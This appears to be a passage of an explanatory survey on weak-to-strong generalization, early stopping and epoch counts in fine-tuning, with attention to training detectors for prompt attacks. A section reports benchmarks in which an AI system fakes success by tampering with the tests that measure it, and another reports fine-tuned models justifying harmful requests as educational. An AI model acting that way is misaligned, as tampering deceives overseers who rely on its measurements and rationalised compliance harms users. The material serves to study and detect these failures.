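Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied this problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They were concerned that people will one day have to supervise models whose work they cannot fully check. To simulate this, they used a small language model to supervise a larger one.

They first fine-tuned the small model on the true labels of half a dataset. Its predictions on the other half became the weak labels, and they fine-tuned the large model, the student, on those. To see what the large model could have achieved, they also fine-tuned a copy of it on the true labels, which gives the ceiling. The performance gap recovered is

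(student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor).

In one of their image experiments, the supervisor's accuracy was 56.6%, the student's was 64.2% and the ceiling was 74.9%. The student therefore recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, or 42%. A smaller student reached 60.7%, but its ceiling was 63.7%, so it recovered 58%. The percentage recovered is useful for comparing ways of training the same student, but not for choosing between students.

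The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family on 22 language tasks with yes-or-no answers, chess puzzles, and reward modelling (predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer). Students nearly always beat their supervisors. The largest students often recovered more than half of the gap on language tasks, but students usually recovered only about 10% in reward modelling. Burns and colleagues suggest that a student can beat its supervisor because it already learned much about the task in pretraining, and the weak labels mainly specify the task.

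### Stopping on weak labels and on true labels

Students also learned some of their supervisors' errors, and more training made this worse. The table shows how much more of the gap students recovered when Burns and colleagues used the true labels to choose the best point to stop training.

| Task | Training length | Stopping in the main experiments | Gain from stopping on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
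| Language tasks | 2 epochs | On weak labels | About 15 points over the end of training, about 10 over stopping on weak labels |
| Reward modelling | 1 epoch | None | About 5 points over the end of training |
| Chess puzzles | 5 epochs | None | Not reported |

On language tasks, stopping on weak labels recovered about 5 percentage points more of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling than not stopping, but it missed most of the possible gain. If that gap is 20 accuracy points, recovering another 15 percent of it adds three accuracy points.

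The student's true accuracy usually rose throughout training when it was close in size to its supervisor, but when the difference was large, accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before the end of the first epoch. A single pass normally prevents a model from memorising its training examples, but the student can still learn the supervisor's systematic errors because they recur in new examples. With unlimited data, a student that fitted the weak labels perfectly would copy its supervisor and be no more accurate.

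Stopping on true labels is oracle selection, because it uses labels that the supervisor is assumed to be unable to provide. Burns and colleagues call it cheating and not a valid method. They also note that noise in the evaluation makes the best test accuracy in a run slightly too high. True labels somewhat influenced the other results too, because the team checked its methods against them many times during development. To limit this leakage, they held out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks.

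In chess, some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model without fine-tuning, so the best training length for them would have been zero. Validation on weak labels would not reveal this whenever fine-tuning made the student agree more with its supervisor.

An estimate of the supervisor's accuracy is enough to detect some copying of its errors. A student that copies no errors can agree with the supervisor at most as often as the supervisor is right, so higher agreement shows that the student has copied some. Burns and colleagues often found agreement noticeably above this level. Lower agreement doesn't rule out copied errors, because the student may also be making other mistakes that reduce agreement.

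Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, which is encouraging, but the errors came from small language models and may be hard for a large model to imitate. Burns and colleagues warn that future models may be very good at predicting what people will say, including where people are wrong. In another experiment, the supervisor used a subset of the student's features, which made it easy to imitate, and the student was hardly better than the supervisor. The student did much better when random errors replaced the supervisor's at the same overall rate.

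### Training the student to copy less

To reduce copying, Burns and colleagues added a confidence loss, which mixes the student's own answer into the training label:

new label = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's answer rounded to 0 or 1.

Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a 30% probability, the student's rounded answer is "yes", and α is 0.75. The new label is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so training pushes the student towards "yes" even though the supervisor gave "no" the higher probability. In the experiments, α rose gradually over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

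The confidence loss raised the median gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. It also made the stopping point less important. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, stopping on true labels had recovered about 15 points more than stopping on weak labels, and the confidence loss reduced this advantage to about 5. However, the loss reinforces the student's mistakes along with its correct answers, and it did slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller students. Setting the rounding threshold also requires knowing the share of "yes" answers, which was half in these balanced datasets.

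Later methods try to remove or replace the wrong labels. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, had the weak model answer each mathematics question ten times and kept only the questions on which its answers mostly agreed. They trained the student on these, used it to answer the discarded questions, and kept its consistent answers. They then trained a fresh copy of the large model on both sets. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, with the gap recovered in brackets.

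| Student | All weak labels | Filtered labels | Filtered and relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 75.2% (7%) | 80.3% (99%) | 81.5% (121%) |
| DeepSeek 67B | 62.4% (51%) | 71.1% (83%) | 72.9% (90%) |

A student can recover more than 100% of the gap because the ceiling is the result of one training run on true labels, not the best possible performance. The figures for Llama also make small differences in accuracy look large. They imply that only 5.6 accuracy points separate its supervisor from its ceiling, so each accuracy point counts as 18 points of gap recovered. With 1,319 test questions, the gain from relabelling is about one standard error. The gain from filtering is much larger and appears with both students.

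Filtering adds a hyperparameter, the consistency threshold. Raising it makes the labels more accurate but removes the hard questions, and beyond some point the student gets worse. On a harder benchmark with five difficulty levels, strict filtering lowered the average level from 3.48 to 2.66. The weak labels can't be used to find the threshold at which the student starts to get worse, because they are least reliable on the discarded questions. Shi and colleagues report the peak result over several thresholds, so their figures seem to include some oracle selection.

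Keeping only the labels the supervisor is most confident about does not always help. Burns and colleagues found that it improved the student when about 60% of the weak labels were right, but not when 70% to 80% were. Other methods use the student's own knowledge. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes a classifier that predicts which questions the student can already answer, so that training uses weak labels only for the rest. *Trust Functions* (2026) proposes learning from a model's internal activations which weak labels to trust. It warns that confidently wrong labels are especially harmful under distribution shift, which is also when filtering by confidence would be least reliable.

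### When theory requires early stopping

In some mathematical models, a student can beat its teacher only if training stops early. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) analyses a small teacher network and a very wide student that trains on the teacher's predictions for the whole input distribution. We can split these predictions into patterns, and the student learns each pattern at its own rate ψ. After training time t, the student has copied a share 1 − e^(−ψt) of that pattern.

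Suppose a pattern with rate 1 carries the true signal and a pattern with rate 0.01 carries the teacher's errors. At t = 5, the student has copied 99% of the signal but only 5% of the errors. At t = 500, it has copied all of the signal and 99% of the errors, and if training never stops, it ends up identical to the teacher.

Oliveira and Paquette show that early stopping can reduce the student's squared error to roughly the square of the teacher's, but no lower. If the target has size 1 and the teacher's squared error is 0.1, the student's can't fall below 0.01. For a common type of network, their result that a student can come close to this limit assumes that certain random features behave like Gaussian ones. The right stopping time depends on how complex the true target is. If the target combines parts of different complexity, those parts may need incompatible stopping times, in which case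 no single time gives the full improvement.

In this model, validation on weak labels cannot identify the right time to stop training. The student's distance from the teacher's labels falls throughout, so a patience rule would never end training.

With a finite training set, early stopping is not always necessary. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, study images made of easy features, hard features and noise, with a teacher that can learn only the easy ones. In their simulation, the teacher was right on 85.1% of test examples, and the outcome depended on how many examples it labelled:

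| Examples labelled by the teacher | Student's test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 75 | Stayed close to the teacher's |
| 2,000 | Ended above the teacher's without early stopping |
| 20,000 | Became almost perfect early, then fell with further training |

Oh and colleagues prove that, with abundant data, the student at some early point in training predicts the true label of every training example, including those the teacher got wrong. They observed the later decline in experiments but did not prove it. Their explanation is that once the student fits the correct labels well, the wrong ones dominate the remaining loss, and the student starts to unlearn the hard features.

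More labels from the same supervisor can therefore make early stopping more important. In adversarial training, by contrast, Wang and colleagues made it less important by adding generated images, which removed robust overfitting. The effects differ because more data reduces sampling noise but not a supervisor's systematic errors.

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) starts from the empirical finding that early stopping limits this overfitting, and analyses how a student can learn the new task while keeping the features it learned in pretraining. In that analysis, the weak model's errors limit the student's accuracy on the task.

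### Choosing the supervisor

Li and Cai (2026) show in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that a less accurate supervisor can be the better choice, because a student inherits only the errors that it can represent. Suppose supervisor A has a squared error of 10, of which the student can represent 1, and supervisor B has a squared error of 4, all of which the student can represent. Apart from a constant that is the same for both, the student's error is 1 with supervisor A and 4 with supervisor B.

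Unlabelled data can't determine the right choice. Li and Cai construct two situations in which each supervisor's labels are the same, but the correct weight on one feature is +½ in one and −½ in the other. Mixing the supervisors' labels so that the student learns a weight of 0 gives a squared regret of ¼ in both situations, and no method without true labels can guarantee less. This is the two-targets argument with a continuous range of choices instead of two candidates.

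A few true labels go a long way here. With m supervisors and n correctly labelled examples, Li and Cai give a method whose expected regret is at most

v(m − 1)/n,

where v bounds the average squared label. If labels are +1 or −1, then v is 1, and 100 true labels are enough to limit the expected regret among mixtures of five supervisors to 0.04. The bound does not depend on the size of the student. However, it requires squared loss and a student whose predictions depend linearly on its training labels, with a stopping time fixed in advance, and all the experiments are synthetic. The labelled examples also have to be a random sample of the inputs. Often people can label only the easy ones reliably.

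### Measurement tampering and trusted data

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) studies what happens when reliable labels exist only for easy cases. Developers often judge an AI system's work by measurements, such as whether its code passes a set of tests. The system may produce good measurements without the desired outcome. In measurement tampering, it does so by interfering with the measurements, for example by changing the tests.

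One of the four benchmarks uses short Python programs in which a "robber" and a "protector" act on a vault containing a diamond. Three measurements check the vault's contents for a diamond's shine, hardness and name. In some programs the diamond is gone, but other code has altered the vault so that all three checks still succeed. Roger and colleagues call these cases "fake positives" and use "real positives" for cases where the diamond is present.

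Each benchmark has a trusted set and an untrusted set. In the trusted set, all measurements match the true outcome, because people understand these cases well enough to rule out tampering. The untrusted set is larger and harder, and it includes some fake positives that the developer hasn't identified. In the diamond benchmark, the training data contain 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones, of which 10% are fake positives.

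Compare a model that perfectly predicts whether all three measurements will be positive with one that perfectly predicts whether the diamond is there. A real diamond almost always makes every measurement positive, so the two models differ almost only on fake positives:

| Data and labels used for scoring | Measurement model | Outcome model |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted set, true outcomes | 100% | 100% |
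| Untrusted set, measurements | 100% | 90% |
| Untrusted set, true outcomes (oracle) | 90% | 100% |

The trusted set has perfect labels but cannot distinguish the two models, however many examples it contains. Adding the untrusted measurements makes the choice worse, since they favour the measurement model. Programs with contradictory measurements don't help either, because the diamond is almost always gone and both models answer "no".

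A few labelled fake positives would solve the problem, but Roger and colleagues deliberately left them out. Labelling them would require a further check, such as human judgement, which the system might fool too. People might also be unable to construct convincing examples of tampering whose true outcome they are sure of.

They instead use contradictory measurements as a training signal. After training a model to predict the measurements, they train a probe on its activations to separate untrusted programs with contradictory measurements from trusted programs. They hope the probe will learn to recognise tampering and will also detect cases where tampering succeeded completely.

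Roger and colleagues chose hyperparameters for these methods by looking for a low validation loss on predicting the measurements, without using true outcomes from the untrusted set. That score would be poor for choosing between the two models in the table, but it makes more sense here because most of the methods start from an accurate measurement model. They disclose that they did use the true outcomes to decide which methods to present in the main part of the paper. The published selection may therefore look somewhat better than a developer could expect.

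The evaluation metric is the AUC for telling real positives from fake ones. A perfect measurement model scores 0.5 because it cannot distinguish the two. With a small language model on the diamond benchmark, the probe for contradictory measurements reached 0.93. On a benchmark of stories about an AI system with a profit target, probes trained on the trusted set scored well below 0.5. These probes had learned a feature that fits the trusted stories but ranks many fake positives above real ones.

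In the benchmark closest to ordinary practice, the task is to distinguish correct programs from those that merely pass their tests. No method beat simple fine-tuning on the available labels there. Roger and colleagues suggest this may be partly because the benchmark's failures leave no clear trace of tampering. They used fixed datasets and did not train any system to avoid detection, so the better results on the diamond benchmark may not hold against a system that learns to keep its measurements consistent.

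## Training for a single epoch

If no available signal shows when to stop, a developer can fix the training length in advance. A common choice is a single epoch. The argument for it has three premises:

1. No score that the developer can compute shows reliably which training length is best for the target.
2. If the developer fixes the length in advance, a misleading score cannot influence it.
3. A model that trains on each example only once has little opportunity to memorise it.

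The second premise is true by definition, but it supports training for any fixed number of epochs, whether one or fifty. The case for one epoch therefore depends on the third premise, which concerns only the source data. The developer still has to choose a learning rate, often with the same validation data whose reliability is in doubt.

### What the first pass guarantees

Let θₜ be the weights just before update t, and zₜ the next training example. Suppose the examples are independent draws from the source distribution. On the first pass, θₜ depends only on earlier examples, so the model has never trained on zₜ. It follows that

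E[∇ℓ(θₜ, zₜ) | θₜ] = ∇S(θₜ) and E[ℓ(θₜ, zₜ) | θₜ] = S(θₜ),

where ℓ is the loss on one example, ∇ its gradient with respect to the weights, and S the expected source loss. The first equation means that each example's gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the source loss. The second means the same for the loss itself, if the developer records it before the model trains on the example. One pass therefore gives a source validation score without any held-out data.

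The loss on a single example is very noisy, so the developer has to average many. If losses have a standard deviation of 1 across examples, the average of the last 2,500 has a standard error of 0.02. But with one example per update, those losses come from 2,500 slightly different models. If the source loss fell steadily by 0.10 over those updates, the average is about 0.05 above the current loss. Komatsuzaki (2019) points out in *One Epoch Is All You Need* that an average over few enough recent batches is close to the test loss, so a separate validation set is not crucial.

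When training repeats an example, the model is no longer independent of it. Suppose a model predicts a number by averaging the numbers it has seen, where the numbers have a variance of 1 and the loss is the squared error. After ten numbers, its expected loss on any new number is 1.1. On one of the first ten it is only 0.9, because each of them has pulled the average towards itself. The gradient is also biased, since its average over the ten numbers is exactly zero even though the model's prediction almost never equals the true mean. A large network can reduce its training loss much further by fitting every training label.

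Near-duplicates, which were common among Akhi's prompts, have the same effect within a single pass. The free validation score is too good because the model has already trained on close copies of some examples it is scored on.

None of this involves the target distribution. In the pooled coloured digits, colour agrees with the label 85% of the time. After only 100 images, the standard error of the observed agreement is about 3.6 points, which puts colour about ten standard errors above chance. One pass over thousands of images is more than enough to learn the shortcut. One pass was also enough for Burns and colleagues' large student models to learn their supervisors' systematic errors.

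### What "one epoch" leaves open

With N unique examples, E epochs and B examples per batch, the number of updates is

U = EN / B.

Nobody can change E alone. Going from eight epochs to one changes at least one other quantity:

| What stays fixed | What changes |
|---|---|
| Unique examples and batch size | One eighth as many updates |
| Updates and batch size | Eight times as many unique examples |
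| Unique examples and updates | Batches one eighth the size |

With 20,480 examples, for instance, one epoch is 80 updates with a batch size of 256 but 640 with a batch size of 32. An experiment that compares one epoch with eight may be measuring the effect of any of these differences.

The first checkpoint of a long run is a poor substitute for a one-epoch model, partly because of the learning-rate schedule. Many developers raise the rate over the first tenth of training and then lower it to zero along half a cosine wave. On this schedule, the rate is still at 99.8% of its peak after the first epoch of an eight-epoch run, but close to zero at the end of a run planned for one epoch.

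### Origin in language-model pretraining

In 2019, when developers commonly made many passes over their training text, Komatsuzaki proposed making only one. Komatsuzaki's paper lists 100 epochs for GPT and 40 for BERT, two early language models. Because text from the internet was cheap compared with computation, Komatsuzaki suggested collecting more of it instead of reusing any.

In the main experiment, a network with 45 million parameters trained for 65,000 updates, making either ten passes over 45 million tokens or one pass over 450 million. The one-pass run matched the ten-pass run's best test loss after about 20,000 updates, a 3.3-fold speed-up. For a smaller network, the speed-up was 1.9-fold. Dropout, a common protection against overfitting, only slowed the one-pass runs.

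These comparisons held the number of updates fixed, so the one-epoch runs had ten times as much unique text. They support replacing repeated text with fresh text when it is available, but they don't show that a developer with a fixed dataset should stop after one pass. The test text also came from the same collection as the training text.

### Repetition against fresh data in reasoning fine-tuning

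The strongest recent evidence against one epoch as a general default comes from fine-tuning language models on reasoning traces, which are worked solutions, often thousands of tokens long and usually from a stronger model. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) fixed training at 51,200 updates of one example each and varied how often each example recurred. Each setting had its own full run and learning-rate schedule.

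The training traces covered mathematics, coding, instruction following and conversation. The tests were GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and two years of AIME, a mathematics competition. The table gives average accuracy in per cent for three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

| Epochs | Unique examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
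| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6 | 25.4 | 21.8 |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5 | 37.6 | 25.7 |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8 | 36.2 | 22.9 |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 |

One epoch was the worst choice for every model, although it used by far the most data. With more epochs, Olmo3-7B's accuracy levelled off, while Qwen3-4B's peaked at eight epochs and then fell by more than half.

Kopiczko and colleagues chose each model's learning rate by its benchmark accuracy in the one-epoch setting and used that rate in every other setting. This is oracle selection, and it favours one epoch, because the other settings might have done better with their own learning rates. The advantage of repetition at this number of updates is therefore probably at least as large as it appears in the table. Qwen3-4B's decline may be partly due to a learning rate that was wrong for many repeats.

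Much of the gain came from learning to finish. The models could write up to 30,000 tokens per answer, and an answer cut off at that limit usually counts as wrong. An additional analysis of Olmo3-7B on GPQA separates the two effects:

| Epochs | Answers finished | Correct among finished answers | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.8% | 43.0% | 13.3% |
| 4 | 61.6% | 45.7% | 28.2% |
| 16 | 98.6% | 40.6% | 40.0% |

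If the one-epoch model had finished 98.6% of its answers and still got 43.0% of those right, it would have scored 42.4% overall, slightly more than the 16-epoch model. This estimate is probably too high, because the questions it finished were likely the easier ones. Repetition may also have improved the reasoning, but we can't tell by how much from these figures.

Another experiment suggests that the models were learning something other than correct answers. Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo3-7B for 16 epochs on 400 traces, using either only traces with correct final answers or only traces with wrong ones. The model trained on wrong answers scored 29.3% on GPQA, and the model trained on correct answers scored 23.4%. Their scores on the two competition tests were close. One possible explanation in the paper is that the wrong traces came from harder problems, which may be more useful to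 train on.

### Dip and recovery

A short run can also make fine-tuning look worse than it is. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained Qwen3-14B on 20,480 mathematics problems with long reasoning traces. After one epoch, the model was much better at mathematics, but it had made limited gains on code and science and followed instructions less well than before. Over eight epochs, performance on several of these other tasks fell, then recovered and ended above the starting level.

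This pattern is a problem for early stopping even when the developer has a held-out domain. A developer who monitored coding accuracy with a short patience could stop training during the dip and conclude that the original model was best.

The longer run had both more updates and more repetition. To separate their effects, Ren and colleagues compared three schedules with 640 updates each. Scores are in per cent.

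| Test | Before fine-tuning | 2,500 examples, 8 epochs, batch 32 | 20,000 examples, 1 epoch, batch 32 | 20,000 examples, 8 epochs, batch 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, mathematics | 14.7 | 61.7 | 48.0 | 66.0 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 37.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 | 55.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond, science | 44.1 | 59.9 | 46.8 | 63.3 |
| IFEval, following instructions | 64.2 | 63.4 | 59.8 | 68.9 |
| HaluEval, recognising invented content | 54.7 | 72.6 | 75.2 | 72.8 |

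The two schedules with batches of 32 differ only in repetition. Eight passes over the small dataset beat one pass over the large one on every test except HaluEval, where one pass was 2.6 points better. The last column shows that unique examples are still valuable. With the same number of epochs and updates, the larger dataset did better on all five tests, although its larger batches meant the model also processed eight times as many examples.

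A developer who sees scores dip cannot assume that more training will reverse the drop. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, gained little or got worse on every test, even late in training. When Ren and colleagues replaced the traces with short human solutions of mixed quality, Qwen3-14B's programming score fell from 37.5% to 20.4% over eight epochs.

The length of the model's answers gives some indication of whether performance is recovering. Length rose sharply during the dip and fell as performance recovered, while small models kept writing long answers. Measuring it requires prompts but no labels, though Ren and colleagues describe it as a coarse diagnostic.

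They also tried to make the model overfit. Sixteen epochs with a decaying learning rate did little harm, and most scores held or improved. With a constant rate, scores on some of the tests outside mathematics declined late in training. When the constant rate was doubled, performance fell broadly, including on mathematics, and answers grew longer again. All three runs lasted 16 epochs, so the number of epochs alone did not determine whether the model overfitted. The dip and recovery also appeared with a constant rate, so learning-rate decay cannot be the only cause of the recovery.

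Safety got worse over the same training. On 300 harmful requests, all three models that Ren and colleagues tested complied much more often after training on the mathematics traces. Training on the same problems and final solutions without the reasoning reduced safety much less. After training on the traces, Qwen3-14B produced reasoning that justified answering, for example by calling a request educational, in 67.3% of responses, compared with 6.3% before fine-tuning. A developer who chose the training length by reasoning scores would not notice the decline in safety.

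### When more epochs hurt other tasks

Older results with smaller models suggest that the best number of epochs is lower. Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *EvoLM*, trained a one-billion-parameter language model from scratch, then fine-tuned it on 100,000 mathematics examples for 1 to 32 epochs. Accuracy on mathematics levelled off at about eight epochs. On code, logic, tables and common-sense questions, it peaked at two to four epochs and then declined. Like Kopiczko and colleagues, they gave each run a complete learning-rate schedule.

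The two studies varied different things. Qi and colleagues kept the examples fixed, so their 32-epoch model received 32 times as many updates as their one-epoch model. The decline could be due to the extra updates, the repetition or both. Their model was also much smaller than the models that benefited from long training in the other studies.

In a second experiment in *EvoLM*, Qi and colleagues fixed training at one epoch and raised the number of examples from 50,000 to 400,000. Performance on mathematics kept improving, but performance on the other tasks fluctuated and sometimes fell. A model can therefore become too specialised even when no example is repeated, as one would expect if each update improves only the source loss.

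### Validation loss against task quality

In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) trained models on four commercial tasks with 5,000 examples each, using separate runs of one, two, four and eight epochs. They tested two models with 8 billion parameters and a smaller one. They trained the 8-billion-parameter models with both full fine-tuning and LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

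Validation loss reached its minimum within about two epochs in every case, and by eight epochs it had risen by 40% to 120% on the harder tasks. But the paper describes answer quality, as graded by another language model, as holding or rising through eight epochs in one place and as not improving in another, so the safest reading is that it did not clearly fall. Early stopping on validation loss would have ended training by about two epochs without improving task quality.

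A different reason to stop early was that the models became worse at following general instructions, as measured by IFEval. On a customer-support task, the score of one fully fine-tuned model fell from 0.73 at two epochs to 0.34 at eight. In a follow-up with 10,000 or 15,000 examples, IFEval scores fell between one and four epochs in 10 of 12 cases, by 0.15 on average. This is the best evidence for short training among these studies. It matters most to developers whose models will receive instructions unlike those in the fine-tuning data.

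O'Neill and colleagues also found that replacing repeated passes over 5,000 examples with 10,000 fresh ones lowered validation loss in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average. In Kopiczko and colleagues' experiments, repetition raised validation loss too, but it improved benchmark accuracy, so the apparent disagreement between the two studies may come from their different measures. O'Neill and colleagues graded answers in the larger runs, but on only 50 examples per model. A score near 50% then has a standard error of about 7 points, which is too large to show whether repetition improved accuracy in those runs as well.

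The grader is also not an independent test, because O'Neill and colleagues built the training examples by revising model outputs until they passed the same kind of evaluation. The graded scores therefore measure performance on the source task, while IFEval is closer to a test under distribution shift.

Agents that act over many steps show a larger gap between loss and performance. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on successful attempts at some types of task in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, and tested it on other types. In runs of up to 50 epochs, validation loss reached its minimum within the first few epochs. Success on the unseen task types often kept rising long afterward, and in several settings it was highest near the end of training.

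The curves were uneven and sometimes dropped sharply late in training, so the last checkpoint was not always a good one. Longer training also didn't remove the shift's effect. In the main experiments, which used a fixed ten epochs, another model solved 98.6% of the familiar tasks but only 34.4% of the unfamiliar ones. Training it to use examples retrieved from past attempts raised its score on unfamiliar tasks to 88.5%, but this required recorded attempts at the unfamiliar task types at test time.

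Validation loss can rise while an agent improves. Suppose two actions are equally good at every step, and the recorded solutions use each half the time. An early model gives each good action a probability of 45% and a bad action 10%. A later model gives one good action 98%, the other 1%, and the bad action 1%.

| | Validation loss per step | Chance of avoiding the bad action for 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
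| Early model | 0.80 | 12% |
| Later model | 2.31 | 82% |

The later model's loss is nearly three times as high because it gives a low probability to an action that would also have worked. It behaves much better if it samples its actions from these probabilities. This explanation does not fully fit the ALFWorld results, because Ferraz and colleagues always took the most probable output. It still shows why the loss on recorded solutions can be a poor measure of success.

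When O'Neill and colleagues fixed the model, dataset and fine-tuning method and trained for one epoch, lower validation loss tended to go with answers that were graded higher across learning rates and batch sizes, with rank correlations of −0.38 to −0.88. A developer might therefore use validation loss to choose a learning rate but not the number of epochs, for which it was less useful.

### Training-token accuracy as a stopping signal

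Kopiczko and colleagues propose a stopping signal that needs no validation data. They measure how often the model's most probable next token matches the one in the trace, using 200 training examples. Once this training-token accuracy approaches 100%, repeating the data further brings little or no benefit.

The signal identified the plateau of Olmo3-7B well, but waiting for complete memorisation was too late for the other two models:

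| Model | Best number of epochs | Training-token accuracy there | Benchmark accuracy there | Benchmark accuracy at 32 epochs, with 100% token accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B | 64 | 100.0% | 38.9% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 16 | 97.7% | 37.6% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 8 | 96.1% | 29.1% | 22.9% |

Stopping at the first setting above 96% would have selected the best setting for both Qwen models and come within 0.4 points of the best on Olmo3-7B. However, that threshold comes from these same models' benchmark results, so it needs to be tested on other models. The settings also came from separate runs with different numbers of unique examples, and the threshold might work differently within one long run.

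Using token accuracy for a shifted target assumes that the model has learned what the target requires by the time it has memorised the traces. This is plausible when the model mainly has to learn a way of working, but much less so when the training data contain a shortcut, because the model can memorise every label and still rely on the shortcut.

### Detectors facing hidden attacks

None of these studies trained a detector and tested it on an unfamiliar attack. Their results give some guidance, but three differences make it risky to copy their training lengths.

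In Kopiczko and colleagues' experiments, much of the benefit of repetition may come from the model learning to finish its answer before it runs out of space. A detector would not get that part of the benefit, because it outputs only a single label.

A model can still learn how to work through a problem from the thousands of tokens in a reasoning trace whose final answer is wrong, whereas the detector learns only the wrong answer from a mislabelled prompt. Repeating the data is therefore riskier for a classifier trained on unreliable labels, because it may memorise them, as the networks in Yuan and colleagues' experiments did.

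The third difference is confidence. Kopiczko and colleagues' models became more certain of their predictions on held-out data with each doubling of the epochs. If the same happened to a detector, the probability it gives an unfamiliar attack of being malicious might fall from 30% to 1%. Both versions would miss the attack at a threshold of 50%, but an operator who sends everything above 20% to a human reviewer would catch it only with the version trained for fewer epochs.

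The HaluEval result also supports shorter training. HaluEval was the only test on which training for a single epoch did better, and judging whether a text contains invented content is closer to a detector's task than solving a mathematics problem is. But this is only one result, and the gain was small.

Short training doesn't protect against shortcuts either. Akhi's classifier, which missed most of the encoded attacks, had trained for only two epochs. If a dataset's formatting reveals the label, one pass is enough for a classifier to learn the association, and more prompts from the same dataset will strengthen it. To reduce the classifier's reliance on the shortcut, the developer has to change the data, for example by adding harmless prompts in the same format as the attacks.

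A developer with several known attack types can test the training length directly. With four types, the developer would withhold each in turn and train separate models for one, two, four and eight epochs. These 16 runs take as much computation as 60 one-epoch runs. If the same length does best whichever type is withheld, the developer has some reason to expect it to suit a new type. If the best length changes with the withheld type, the developer has little reason to prefer any particular length.

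### When one epoch is a defensible default

Training for one epoch is easiest to justify when a developer fine-tunes a pretrained classifier on a large and varied dataset, suspects that some labels are wrong, and has no labelled domain that resembles the target. The model already has useful features, so it needs fewer updates than a network trained from scratch, and additional passes mainly help it memorise the wrong labels. If the model also has to keep its general abilities, the IFEval results are another reason to train briefly.

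The dataset has to be large enough for the model to learn the source task in one pass. With batches of 32, one epoch on Fomin's 105,000 prompts is about 3,300 updates, but on 400 prompts it is 13. If the training loss is still falling quickly at the end of the epoch, the model has probably had too little training. A flat loss curve is less informative when the learning rate has fallen close to zero, because the model can then hardly change.

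The developer also needs a default learning rate to avoid tuning it on source data. For LoRA, O'Neill and colleagues found that a rate of 0.001 gave a validation loss within 0.01 of the best across models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Their runs lasted one epoch, but they tested only four tasks and no shifted target.

One epoch is a poor default for training on long reasoning traces, where all three models in Kopiczko and colleagues' study did much better with repetition. It is also too short for adversarial training from scratch, where Rice and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network became most robust only after about 100 epochs. With a few hundred labelled examples, it makes more sense to fix the number of updates at a value that has worked for similar models, even though this means repeating the examples.
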